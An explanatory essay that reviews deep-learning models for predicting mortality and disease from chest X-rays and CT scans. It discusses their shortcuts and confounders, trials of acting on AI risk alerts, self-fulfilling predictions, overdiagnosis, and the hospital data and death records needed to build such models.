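Two years before CXR-risk, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2017), in *Precision Radiology*, tried to predict five-year mortality from routine chest CT scans at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They took 24 patients over 60 who had died within five years of a scan, and paired each with a survivor of the same age and sex whose scan came from the same source (the emergency department, a ward or an outpatient clinic). They excluded anyone with active cancer or visible acute disease. The ethics committee did not require the patients' consent because the data already existed.

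This design is better than CXR-risk's for finding out what a scan adds, because the patients in each pair have the same age and sex, so a model can't improve its predictions by inferring them from the image. But 48 patients are far too few. The team trained on five sixths of the scans, tested on the remaining eight or so, and repeated this until every scan had been in a test group. The network's average AUC was 0.677, with a standard deviation of 0.214 between rounds. This was not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.09), though its accuracy of 69% was (p = 0.03).

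Besides training the network, the team built a risk score whose results look much more impressive but are less reliable. They measured 15,957 features of the scans, such as the texture of bone and the density of the heart, and combined five of them into the score. Of the patients with high scores, 87% died within five years, compared with 8% of those with low scores. But the team tested the score on the same 48 patients they had used to pick the five features. With almost 16,000 features to choose from, some will by chance separate the 24 patients who died from the 24 who survived. When the team tested a model based on such features on patients it had not learned from, the AUC was 0.646, slightly below the network's.

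Oakden-Rayner and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept, and it's best read that way. CXR-risk, developed on data from almost 900 times as many people, showed that the signal was real but did not repeat the matching.

### Later chest X-ray models

*Deep Learning to Estimate Biological Age From Chest Radiographs* (2021) describes CXR-Age, a model that expresses the risk of death as an age in years. Its developers built the model with X-rays from 116,035 people, then tested it on 40,967 people from PLCO and 5,414 from NLST. In PLCO, the death rate rose 2.26-fold with each extra five years of CXR-Age, compared with 1.77-fold for each extra five years of actual age.

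CXR-Age's bigger hazard ratio doesn't by itself show that it predicts death better than actual age, because the comparison depends on how widely each kind of age is spread. If the model's ages are bunched closer together than actual ages, a five-year step covers more of the group and will have a bigger hazard ratio, even if the model is no better at ranking people by risk. More usefully, CXR-Age improved predictions when the developers added it to actual age, other risk factors and radiologists' findings. The improvement was statistically significant, although with 41,000 people even a tiny improvement would be.

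Two later models predict narrower outcomes, which would give a doctor a better idea of what to do. CXR Lung-Risk, which Weiss, Raghu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning to estimate lung disease mortality from chest radiographs*, trained on 147,497 X-rays from 40,643 people in PLCO, predicts death from lung disease, including lung cancer. The team found an unusual way around censoring. Each person's label was an age:

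label = current age + (expected age at death − actual age at death)

The expected age at death comes from American life tables. If the tables expect a man of 65 to reach 83, but he dies of emphysema at 73, he has died 10 years early, so his label is 65 + 10 = 75. For people who had not died of lung disease, a separate statistical model predicted the missing age at death from known risk factors.

This gives every X-ray a usable label, but it means the network learns less from actual outcomes. In the PLCO test group, only about 5% of people died of lung disease. If the training group was similar, around 19 in 20 labels were predictions from known risk factors, and the network was mostly learning to infer those risk factors from an X-ray.

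Adding CXR Lung-Risk to a model that already included age, sex, race, smoking, the number of cigarettes smoked over a lifetime and several illnesses raised the C-index from 0.81 to 0.83 in PLCO and from 0.72 to 0.76 in NLST. These gains were similar to those for CXR-risk. Among 407 hospital patients who already had lung cancer, the C-index rose only from 0.75 to 0.76. The hazard ratios were again much larger than these gains would suggest, up to 11.86 after adjustment. Weiss and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the small size of the top group, which held 306 of the 10,155 people in PLCO. The C-index can rise only slightly when a model is very informative about 3% of people but barely changes the ranking of everyone else.

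The other model, CXR CVD-Risk, predicts heart attacks, strokes and similar events within ten years. Weiss, Raghu and colleagues developed it with trial data but tested it on outpatients' records and routine X-rays, which is closer to the proposal (*Deep Learning to Estimate Cardiovascular Risk From Chest Radiographs*, 2024). Doctors normally estimate this risk with a calculator that needs the patient's age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and a few other facts. The records held all of these for 2,132 patients. After the team adjusted for the calculator's score, patients the model rated as high risk had 1.88 times the rate of events (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 2.85), so the X-ray added information beyond age and sex.

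Another 8,869 patients had no score because some of the facts needed to calculate it were missing. Among them, people with a predicted risk of at least 7.5% had 1.73 times the event rate of the rest, after adjustment for the available risk factors. The most practical use of such a model may be for patients like these, who outnumbered those with a score by four to one. It could help pick out people who ought to have their cholesterol measured, using X-rays that a hospital already holds.

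Weiss, Taron and colleagues (2021), in *Radiologists can visually predict mortality risk*, found that radiologists could judge the risk of death from their overall impression of a chest X-ray about as well as a deep learning network could. This counts against the strongest form of the first premise, that the signs are invisible to people. It doesn't count against a weaker form, that the information goes unreported because radiologists don't routinely estimate anyone's chance of dying. CXR-risk can supply that estimate in less than half a second.

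### CT models since 2022

A CT scan shows the body in three dimensions, so it should contain more information than an X-ray. It is hard to say how much more, because many developers compare their models only with other image models.

One exception, *Deep Learning-Based Long Term Mortality Prediction in the National Lung Screening Trial* (Lu, Aslani and colleagues, 2022), returned to the matched design of the Adelaide study. The London team, which was unconnected with CXR-risk, matched participants on age, sex and smoking history, then predicted death from cardiovascular or respiratory disease with an AUC of 0.73. Age and sex can't explain that figure, but the model also used clinical information, so the figure doesn't reflect the scan alone. *AI-driven preclinical disease risk assessment using imaging in UK biobank* (2025) applies matching to later disease, pairing volunteers who fell ill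 within three years of a scan with healthy ones of similar age, sex, weight for height and ethnicity. Using equal numbers of sick and healthy people makes the comparison clean, but the resulting probabilities would be far too high for ordinary patients, most of whom stay well.

A model can also predict death without being trained on records of who died. Nürnberg, Bernatz and colleagues (2026), in *Coronary artery calcification assessment in National Lung Screening Trial CT images (DeepCAC2)*, trained a network to find calcium in the heart's arteries using reader labels, in this case 778 scans on which experts had marked the calcium by hand. The team then ran the network on the NLST scans and compared the results with who died. Among 23,011 people, 1,624 of whom died, those with the most calcium had 2.05 times the death rate of those with none, after adjustment for age, sex, smoking and a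 history of heart disease.

The calcium score adds predictive information to age and sex, and a doctor knows what a high score means. The prediction combining all three had a C-index of 0.685. Nürnberg and colleagues don't give the figure without calcium, which would have shown how much of the ranking depends on the scan. Their result is a reason to temper enthusiasm for outcome labels, because a few hundred expert markings of one well-understood sign went some way towards predicting death.

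*OrganLens* (Ge, Li and colleagues, July 2026) takes a third approach. It first trains a network on CT images without any medical labels, by having it produce matching descriptions of different crops of the same image. An input specifies which of 11 organs to describe, so the network produces separate descriptions of the heart, the lungs and so on. *OrganLens* then uses patients' outcomes to fit a small Cox model to these descriptions for each cause of death or later disease. Most of the training therefore needs no follow-up data, which matters when scans are plentiful but few are linked to a later death.

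In NLST, the lung descriptions had a C-index of 0.780 for death from lung cancer, 0.935 for death from respiratory disease and 0.960 for death from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which includes emphysema. The average across nine outcomes was 0.789, compared with 0.772 for the best rival model, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate hospital collection, the average across eight later diseases and other outcomes was 0.741, compared with 0.721, and that difference was statistically significant.

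Ge and colleagues compared their model only with other image models, and they don't report how well age and sex alone would have done. The CXR Lung-Risk study provides a rough benchmark. In the X-ray half of the same trial, age, sex, smoking and other risk factors predicted lung-disease deaths with a C-index of 0.72. Most of those deaths were from lung cancer, so the outcomes differ, but the model's 0.935 is so much higher that age and sex are unlikely to account for it. The model more likely did well because CT shows emphysema very clearly. Many people who die of COPD were diagnosed years earlier, and in those cases the model is detecting a disease their doctors already knew about.

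One participant's scans illustrate the same difficulty. OrganLens estimated the five-year risk of death from lung cancer at 9.9% on the first scan, 10.7% a year later and 39.0% on the third, and the person died of lung cancer less than two years after the third scan. The jump is limited evidence of a successful warning, because a radiologist had also marked an abnormality on the third scan and the model's estimate had barely changed on the second. The percentages themselves are also uncertain because the team did not check calibration.

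Percival, the University of Pennsylvania model announced in October 2026, has the data closest to what supporters of the proposal want. Its scans come from a biobank with records of more than 350,000 patients, collected over two decades across one health system. Penn Medicine reports that it flagged pancreatic cancer, cirrhosis and bacterial pneumonia much more reliably than TotalSegmentator, but this is a weak comparison because TotalSegmentator is a tool for outlining organs. The announcement gives no AUC or hazard ratio for future disease and no comparison with age and sex. NIH likewise compares Merlin's 75% success rate in ranking patients by five-year disease risk with another image model's 68%, not with predictions from age and sex. Neither announcement shows that the model would predict disease better than a doctor who knew the patient's age, sex and medical history.

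## Whether predicting death helps to diagnose or treat anyone

A model that gave the man with the cough a high risk of dying within ten years would have been right, but possibly for a reason unrelated to his heart disease, such as his age or the type of machine that took the X-ray. Even if the model had detected the heart disease, his doctor might not have been able to do anything useful with the score.

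People often confuse three claims about these models: that they rank patients correctly by risk, that they have detected disease, and that acting on their output improves health. AUCs and hazard ratios are evidence only for the first. To show that a model has detected disease, researchers have to rule out other things it could be using to make its predictions. To show that acting on its output improves health, they have to give the output to doctors and compare patients' outcomes with and without it.

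### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration of a shortcut in X-ray models. The team trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the NIH's research hospital, then tested them on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The labels came from radiologists' reports, but a shortcut works the same way with outcome labels.

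Radiologists had reported possible pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. The combined figure was higher because, in most of the pairs that the AUC compares, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so a network could rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

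In Indiana the network's AUC was 0.815. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so that figure is imprecise, but a further experiment supports the same explanation. The researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, which made the shortcut useful in training, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

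A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own, so cropping out the markers would not have helped. Training at a single hospital doesn't solve the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, because the two used machines from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could use this difference to predict it.

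External validation catches shortcuts that are peculiar to one hospital. To catch those that many hospitals share, researchers can use a matched test set, in which patients with and without the outcome are alike in everything except the disease. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes such a test of a network that found hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC was 0.76 when the researchers matched patients on age and sex, and 0.67 when they also matched on weight for height, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing, when they also matched on how the hospital had handled the patient, such as which scanner it used and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

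A model can still do well on the matched test. When Badgeley and colleagues applied the test to another group's hip-fracture model, the AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer facts to match on.

A model that predicts death is probably even more likely to learn shortcuts than one that detects fractures, because so much of how a hospital handles patients depends on how ill the staff think they are. CXR-risk is safer than most such models. Its X-rays came from screening trials, in which everybody had the same kind of X-ray for the same reason, and it still ranked people by risk fairly well in a second trial. A model trained on a hospital's archive would lack that protection, and its developers would need to match patients on the scanner, the ward and the urgency of the request.

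### Treatment and race in the picture

Some shortcuts involve the patient's body. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest to drain the trapped air, and the tube is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. Zech and colleagues warn that a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It would then do badly in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung do not yet have a tube. Testing the model at another hospital might not reveal this, since doctors there use the same tubes.

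The remedy is to measure accuracy separately in patients with and without the device. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) reports that a model for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.94 in patients with a chest tube and 0.77 in those without.

Pacemakers and the wires left by heart surgery can make a mortality model seem more useful than it is. Patients who have them are more likely to die, so the prediction is accurate and will remain accurate at other hospitals. But the doctor already knows about the pacemaker. A fair test of what the model adds would leave out patients with visible devices, or at least adjust for the illnesses that led to them.

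Networks can also predict a patient's race from a scan. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and obtained AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays. Radiologists can't do this, and nobody has fully explained how the networks do. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, so differences in build don't explain it. The networks still succeeded after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that people could not recognise them as X-rays.

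This matters for mortality models because Black Americans die younger on average than white Americans, partly because of poverty and poorer access to care. A model trained on deaths could reduce its penalty by giving Black patients higher scores, without finding any disease in them. Networks can detect race, but a given model may not use it. Researchers can check by calculating the AUC and calibration within each racial group. If much of the ranking came from race, the AUC within groups will be lower than the overall AUC, as it was within each hospital in the pneumonia study.

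In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that networks which encoded more information about race, sex and age tended to have larger gaps in accuracy between groups. Methods that closed these gaps at the hospital where a model was trained often did not close them at other hospitals.

### How good treatment hides a high risk

The models discussed so far score patients as high-risk for the wrong reason, but a model can also score a dangerously ill patient as low-risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that used hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One of the models learned to treat asthma as lowering the risk of death.

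The pattern in the records was real because hospitals sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to send home, they would have withheld the treatment that made these patients look safe.

Ordinary accuracy tests don't expose this error, because a model that scores asthma patients as low-risk gets a better AUC than one that doesn't at any hospital that treats them the same way. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients because they could see the asthma rule in a simpler model but couldn't tell what similar rules the network might contain.

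Caruana and colleagues' solution was a model that adds up a separate, visible contribution from each fact about the patient. Doctors can find the contribution from asthma and remove it. A network that reads X-rays has no such list, because its inputs are the brightness values of pixels. Its developers can instead find out what treatment patients had after the scan, and check whether those with low scores had more treatment than others with the same disease.

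A more thorough solution is to ask whether a patient would die within five years without surgery, rather than whether they will die within five years. To answer this, researchers need to compare similar patients who did and did not have the surgery. They can't do that with an archive of scans linked only to a death register, because it doesn't record who had surgery.

### The trial in Taiwan

In one randomised trial, patients lived longer when their doctors received a model's predictions of death. The model used electrocardiograms (ECGs) rather than scans. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin and does not produce an image of the organs. But the model learned from patients' survival, so the trial is the nearest available test of whether acting on such predictions helps.

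Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomly assigned each of 15,965 patients, under the care of 39 doctors at two hospitals, to an intervention or control group. Doctors treated the control group as usual. For patients in the intervention group, doctors received the model's report, along with a warning message if the patient's risk score was higher than that of 95% of people in an earlier, broader population. Because hospital patients are sicker than that population, about 10% of those in the emergency department and on the wards exceeded this threshold.

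Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group had died, a difference of about one death per 140 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

Nearly all the benefit went to patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). The cardiologist Eric Topol puts the reduction in this group at about 7 deaths per 100 patients (*When medical AI is lifesaving*). If a tenth of patients were high-risk, that reduction would account for the whole difference of 0.7 percentage points between the two groups. This pattern makes chance a less likely explanation, because the alerts should have helped only patients whose doctors received one.

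It is less clear how the warnings saved lives. High-risk patients in the intervention group had more intensive care than those in the control group. Heart disease killed 0.2% of them, against 2.4% of the high-risk patients in the control group, but that difference is only about a third of the 7-point difference in deaths from all causes. Most of the avoided deaths were therefore from other causes, even though the warning came from a heart tracing. In the control group, high scores were also associated with death from cancer and from sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to an infection. The warnings may have made doctors look again at patients who were sicker than they had thought, whatever the illness.

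There are reasons for caution. The upper end of the main confidence interval is very close to 1, and a value of 1 would mean no effect. The same doctors treated both groups, so if intensive care beds were scarce, some of the gain for patients with warnings could have come from beds that would otherwise have gone to patients without them. Many members of the team may also profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

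No second trial of the same kind has yet confirmed the result. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, found no other randomised trial with a reduction in deaths as its primary outcome. In another ECG trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025), a model alerted doctors to signs of a weakly pumping heart. About 17% of patients in each group later had a heart ultrasound, so the alerts did not lead doctors to order more ultrasounds. There was also no difference in deaths between the groups (hazard ratio 1.00).

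The Taiwanese patients also differed from the man with the cough in that they were in hospital, some were weeks from death, and an intensive care unit was nearby. A doctor who learns that a man in a clinic has a high risk of dying within the next ten years has no equivalent response.

### What trials with scans have found

PLCO, the trial that supplied most of CXR-risk's data, tested whether screening people with chest X-rays saves lives. Researchers offered half of the participants yearly screening X-rays and left the other half to their usual care. Radiologists reported anything suspicious to the participants and their doctors. *Screening by Chest Radiograph and Lung Cancer Mortality* (Oken, Hocking and colleagues, 2011) reports no real difference in lung cancer deaths after 13 years, with 1,213 in the screening group and 1,230 in the other, out of about 77,000 people in each.

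This shows that doctors can find abnormalities on X-rays, follow them up, and still not prevent deaths from the disease they were looking for. It doesn't refute the case for CXR-risk, because the radiologists were looking for tumours and not estimating anyone's general risk of death. NLST, the other trial that Lu and colleagues used, had a more encouraging result. Screening with CT led to 20% fewer lung cancer deaths than screening with X-rays, presumably because CT shows tumours early enough for surgeons to remove them.

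As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have tested whether patients live longer when doctors receive a prediction of death based on a routine scan. The closest is a Swedish trial of breast screening, ScreenTrustMRI, whose main results came out in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026. The team ran software on mammograms that radiologists had read as clear. The software combines three models, which, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, assess a woman's underlying risk, the chance that her breast tissue is masking a tumour, and any suspicious signs. Among 1,315 women with high scores, the team then compared those who had an additional MRI scan with those who did not.

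*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that over 27 months, doctors found a cancer late in 26.1 per 1,000 women without the MRI, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 women with it. A cancer counted as late if it came to light between screening rounds, was an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm, or had reached the lymph nodes. If the groups were of similar size, these rates amount to roughly 17 women without the MRI and 3 with it.

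This is good evidence that a risk score from a normal-looking scan can lead to earlier diagnosis. Whether it saves lives is still unknown, because the trial counted late diagnoses, not deaths. Because every woman in the comparison had a high score, the trial tested the MRI more directly than the software. To argue that the software chose the right women, the team compared its result with an earlier trial that selected women for MRI by breast density. MRI prevented 19.4 cancer diagnoses between screening rounds per 1,000 women in the Swedish trial and 4.1 in the earlier one, but the two trials studied different groups of women.

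Other trials have tested software that looks for a disease already visible on the scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 105,934 women that used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. Women whose mammograms had AI support had 12% fewer cancers between screening rounds, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. But the researchers designed the trial to test whether AI support was no worse than standard reading, so the 12% is weaker evidence that it is better.

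In another randomised trial, AI checked chest X-rays for signs of osteoporosis, or weak bones, and people it flagged could have a bone-density scan. Doctors newly diagnosed the disease in 11% of this group and 1.1% of the control group, and the first group was also more likely to start treatment (AuntMinnie's *AI could improve DEXA screening for osteoporosis*). These figures don't show that anyone avoided a broken bone.

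A correct warning can fail to help the patient. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports an English trial in which AI checked 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors. On randomly chosen days, the software moved abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue. The median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the reordering and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

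The delay came after the report, while patients waited for scanners and appointments. In an earlier study by members of the same team, staff read X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day. This cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32, a far greater effect than changing the order in which radiologists read the X-rays.

The English data offer weak evidence that AI could help in another way. Of the 558 people with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the radiologist called normal and the AI called abnormal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for those whose X-ray both called abnormal, so acting on the AI's findings might have led to diagnosis about two months sooner for some of them. But this would require a lot of checking. The AI and the radiologist disagreed on 30% of all X-rays, and when experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements,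 they found nothing to act on in about four fifths.

A trial at Massachusetts General Hospital comes closer to the use that Lu and colleagues had in mind. Veeva's *Deep learning using chest X-rays to identify high risk patients* lists Michael Lu as the trial's contact. The trial uses a related model, CXR-LC, to estimate current and former smokers' six-year risk of lung cancer from X-rays they have already had. If the risk is high, an alert prompts the doctor to discuss CT screening. The team plans to enrol 1,500 people, according to FindATrial's *AI analysis of chest X-rays to identify people*, and the trial listing on Syfrah gives the main outcome as whether they have a screening CT within six months. This is a sensible outcome to measure because NLST has already shown that CT screening saves lives among heavy smokers. But the trial may also offer CT to flagged smokers who don't meet the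 usual screening criteria, and the benefit to them is less certain.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, its accuracy no longer reliably indicates whether it helps patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a model can harm patients and still rank them accurately by risk after doctors start using it.

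Suppose 200 patients have the same serious illness, and a model scores 100 of them as hopeless. At first doctors treat everyone, and 70 of the "hopeless" patients die, along with 20 of the others. The hospital then stops treating patients with hopeless scores. The next 200 patients would have the same chances of survival if treated, but 95 of the 100 who are scored as hopeless and left untreated die.

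| | Doctors treat everyone | Doctors follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 patients scored as hopeless | 70 | 95 |
| Deaths among 100 other patients | 20 | 20 |
| Correct predictions | 150 of 200 (75%) | 175 of 200 (87.5%) |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The model has caused 25 deaths, but both measures of its accuracy have improved. A manager who looked only at the last two rows would conclude that it was working better than before.

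At first, checking calibration shows that something has changed, for example if the model predicted a 70% risk for the hopeless group and 95% of them died. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the model will learn to predict 95%, and the discrepancy will disappear. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also point out that if a model is well calibrated both before and after it comes into use, the death rates at each level of predicted risk have stayed the same, so the model has not helped.

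In the Taiwanese trial, doctors prevented some of the deaths that the model had predicted, which made its predictions look less accurate. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC could therefore discard software that was saving lives.

Comparing patients' outcomes instead of measuring the model's accuracy avoids both mistakes. A hospital could withhold the scores for a random share of patients and compare the death rates in the two groups. This comparison is most needed in intensive care, where doctors already withdraw life support from patients they expect to die. A model trained on those patients' records would learn from decisions to stop treatment as well as from the illness.

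### Overdiagnosis and a risk that names no disease

A doctor who sees a high predicted risk of death, with no explanation, will probably want to order more tests. These can lead to overdiagnosis, the discovery of a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. Unlike in a false alarm, the diagnosis is correct, and nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed. For example, a man might have surgery for a slow-growing tumour, believe that it saved his life, and die of a stroke 15 years later, before the tumour would have harmed him.

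Overdiagnosis shows up only in population statistics. In South Korea, doctors began offering cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid alongside other cancer screening. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014), in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"*, found that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993, while the death rate from the disease had barely changed. Most of the patients diagnosed had part or all of the thyroid removed.

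For the same reason, counts of the cancers that AI finds are hard to interpret. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports that a multinational study found 209 undiagnosed lung cancers among nearly 500,000 routine X-rays, or about one in 2,400. Some of those patients may live longer because their cancer was found. Others may have tumours that were too advanced to cure or too slow-growing to harm them. Only a comparison group could show how many patients are in each category.

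More findings also lead to more follow-up, even when there is no cancer. *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (ReachMD, 2026) reports on a randomised trial of chest CT at voluntary health check-ups. Radiologists found lung nodules in 52.9% of people when using AI and 32.6% when not using it. They recommended more repeat scans in the AI group, but doctors diagnosed no lung cancers in either group during the reported follow-up.

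Outcome labels could in principle reduce overdiagnosis. A model trained on cancer diagnoses learns to give harmless tumours high scores, whereas a model trained on deaths isn't trained to do so, because those tumours don't kill anyone. This advantage is lost if a high score leads to a full-body CT scan, which will show harmless abnormalities along with dangerous ones.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that CXR-risk "does not specify a disease to be treated". A high score could still remind doctors of recommended care that a patient has missed. Such gaps are common. Lu's team cites figures that 95% of Americans eligible for CT lung screening did not have it, and that a third of people who should take a statin did not. But a clinic can find these patients from their age, smoking history and cholesterol, without the score. The model helps only if doctors or patients act on an alarming score after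 a routine reminder has failed, and a trial could test that quite cheaply.

ECG models have the same problem. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for mortality and cardiovascular risk estimation* (Sau, Pastika and colleagues, 2024) gives the lack of "actionability at an individual patient level" as one reason doctors had not adopted them. Some very ill patients are exceptions, because a high short-term risk might prompt closer monitoring or a conversation about what care they want, and neither requires a diagnosis.

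For people who feel well, a model that predicts a particular disease is more useful than one that predicts death from any cause. A warning from CXR CVD-Risk could lead a doctor to prescribe a statin, and trials have shown that statins prevent heart attacks in people at high risk. Researchers still need to test whether such warnings lead more of the people who would benefit to take statins. A prediction of death from any cause doesn't point to a particular treatment, so the developers of a model trained on all-cause mortality would have to show both that doctors can find something to treat and that treating it helps.

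## The data required, and what asking for consent does to it

To include the man with the cough in a training set, researchers need his X-ray, its date and the date of his death. To check for shortcuts, they also need to know which machine took the X-ray, whether he was on a ward or in a clinic, and what treatment he had afterwards. They need the same facts about many thousands of other people, most of whom survived.

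The death records have to cover people who died at home or in another city. If a death is missing, the patient is labelled a survivor, and the model may learn that a dangerous sign is harmless. The scans also have to be old, because in December 2026 researchers can know that a patient survived for ten years after a scan only if it dates from 2016 or earlier. The patients should come from several hospitals and varied backgrounds, because a model trained in one place can learn that hospital's practices instead of signs of disease.

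Many American hospitals don't hold all of this, so researchers have to assemble it. Stanford Medicine's *Data Lake Evolution* describes how Stanford does this for cancer patients by combining death dates in its clinical database with its cancer registry's record of which patients have died. The man with the cough died of heart disease, so a cancer registry would not have helped. For patients like him, researchers need a general register such as the National Death Index, which Lu and colleagues used for CXR-risk.

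### Why deaths matter more than scans

Lu and colleagues developed CXR-risk with 85,748 X-rays from 41,856 people, of whom 5,416 died. The number of deaths was the main limit on what the model could learn. Two X-rays of the same woman taken a year apart show nearly the same chest and have the same outcome, so the second adds little. Beyond a certain point, extra survivors also add little.

Suppose researchers want to know how much a certain sign on an X-ray raises the death rate. They estimate a hazard ratio, and the uncertainty in its logarithm is roughly:

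standard error = √(1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₀)

Here *d*₁ is the number of deaths among people with the sign and *d*₀ the number among people without it. The number of survivors doesn't appear in the formula. If 10 people with the sign died and 90 without it, the standard error is 0.33. An observed hazard ratio of 2 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about 1.04 to 3.8, which is compatible with almost no effect or with nearly four times the hazard. With ten times as many deaths, the interval would run from 1.6 to 2.5. A neural network is far more complicated than one hazard ratio, but what it learns about a sign is also imprecise if few of the patients who died had that sign.

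Researchers can record more deaths by following people for longer. In the PLCO test group, people died at a rate of 11.9 per 1,000 a year. At that rate, the 41,856 people in the development group would have had about 500 deaths in one year, and Lu and colleagues would have needed about 455,000 people to record 5,416 deaths in that time. A model trained on one year of deaths would also have been different, because the signs that someone will die within months differ from the signs that someone will die within ten years.

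Scans are plentiful. In *Pillar-0*, Agrawal, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than 155,000 CT and MRI scans from a single academic centre. A network can first learn to describe images from scans without labels, as OrganLens did, but it can't learn who is likely to die from scans without outcomes.

The shortage of recorded deaths to train on is worst for minorities. The CXR-risk development group included 2,451 Black and 775 Hispanic participants. If they died at the same rate as everyone else, the group included about 320 deaths among Black participants and 100 among Hispanic participants.

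### What Nightingale Open Science ran into

Nightingale Open Science, the platform that Mullainathan and Obermeyer founded, launched in December 2021 with $6 million in funding and about 40 terabytes of data, according to Tech Brew's *A 40-terabyte dataset could make AI more useful to doctors*. Its staff work inside a partner hospital's computer system, where they link each image to health records, cancer registries and Social Security death data, which include deaths missing from hospital files. They remove patients' identifiers only after linking the data.

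The founders already knew how hard it was to get hospital data. Their study of heart-attack testing took more than eight years, though Mullainathan and Obermeyer accept part of the blame. Both worked at the same university, but only the one who was also employed by the affiliated hospital could use its records. The hospital had stored its ECGs as PDF pictures, so the team had to write software to turn them back into numbers.

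Nightingale then met problems that had little to do with medicine. Some hospitals had signed contracts that let the company running their image archive charge for every image they took out, even though the hospitals owned the images. A fee that is trivial for one patient can make a whole archive unaffordable to export. Other data had been deleted and could no longer be linked to outcomes. One leading hospital began overwriting heart and oxygen recordings from its bedside monitors 24 hours after a patient went home, because it thought it was short of storage space.

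Hospital lawyers were another obstacle. Nightingale's founders believed that American and European law clearly allowed hospitals to share de-identified data for research, but many legal teams were stricter. The founders blamed incentives, since a legal team's job is often to protect the hospital from risk, not to weigh that risk against the benefit to patients. It helped to offer a standard agreement that other hospitals had already signed.

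International sharing has since become harder. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts the transfer of bulk health data to six countries, including China and Russia. PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) explains how the medical data repository changed its access policies to comply.

Nightingale is still running, and by April 2024 it had more than 160 terabytes of data and users from over 50 countries, according to Chicago Booth's *Nightingale Open Science Expands Data Access* (2024). Researchers may use the data only for non-commercial work and cannot download them. Chicago Booth's *Nightingale Open Science* lists the collection's topics as heart attack, the spread of cancer, cardiac arrest, bone ageing and Covid-19, which are narrower than long-term survival after a routine scan. A joint Berkeley and UCSF programme also offers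 the collection free to its own researchers and students, and UCSF's *Nightingale Open Science* gives the collection's size as more than 400,000 images and other items.

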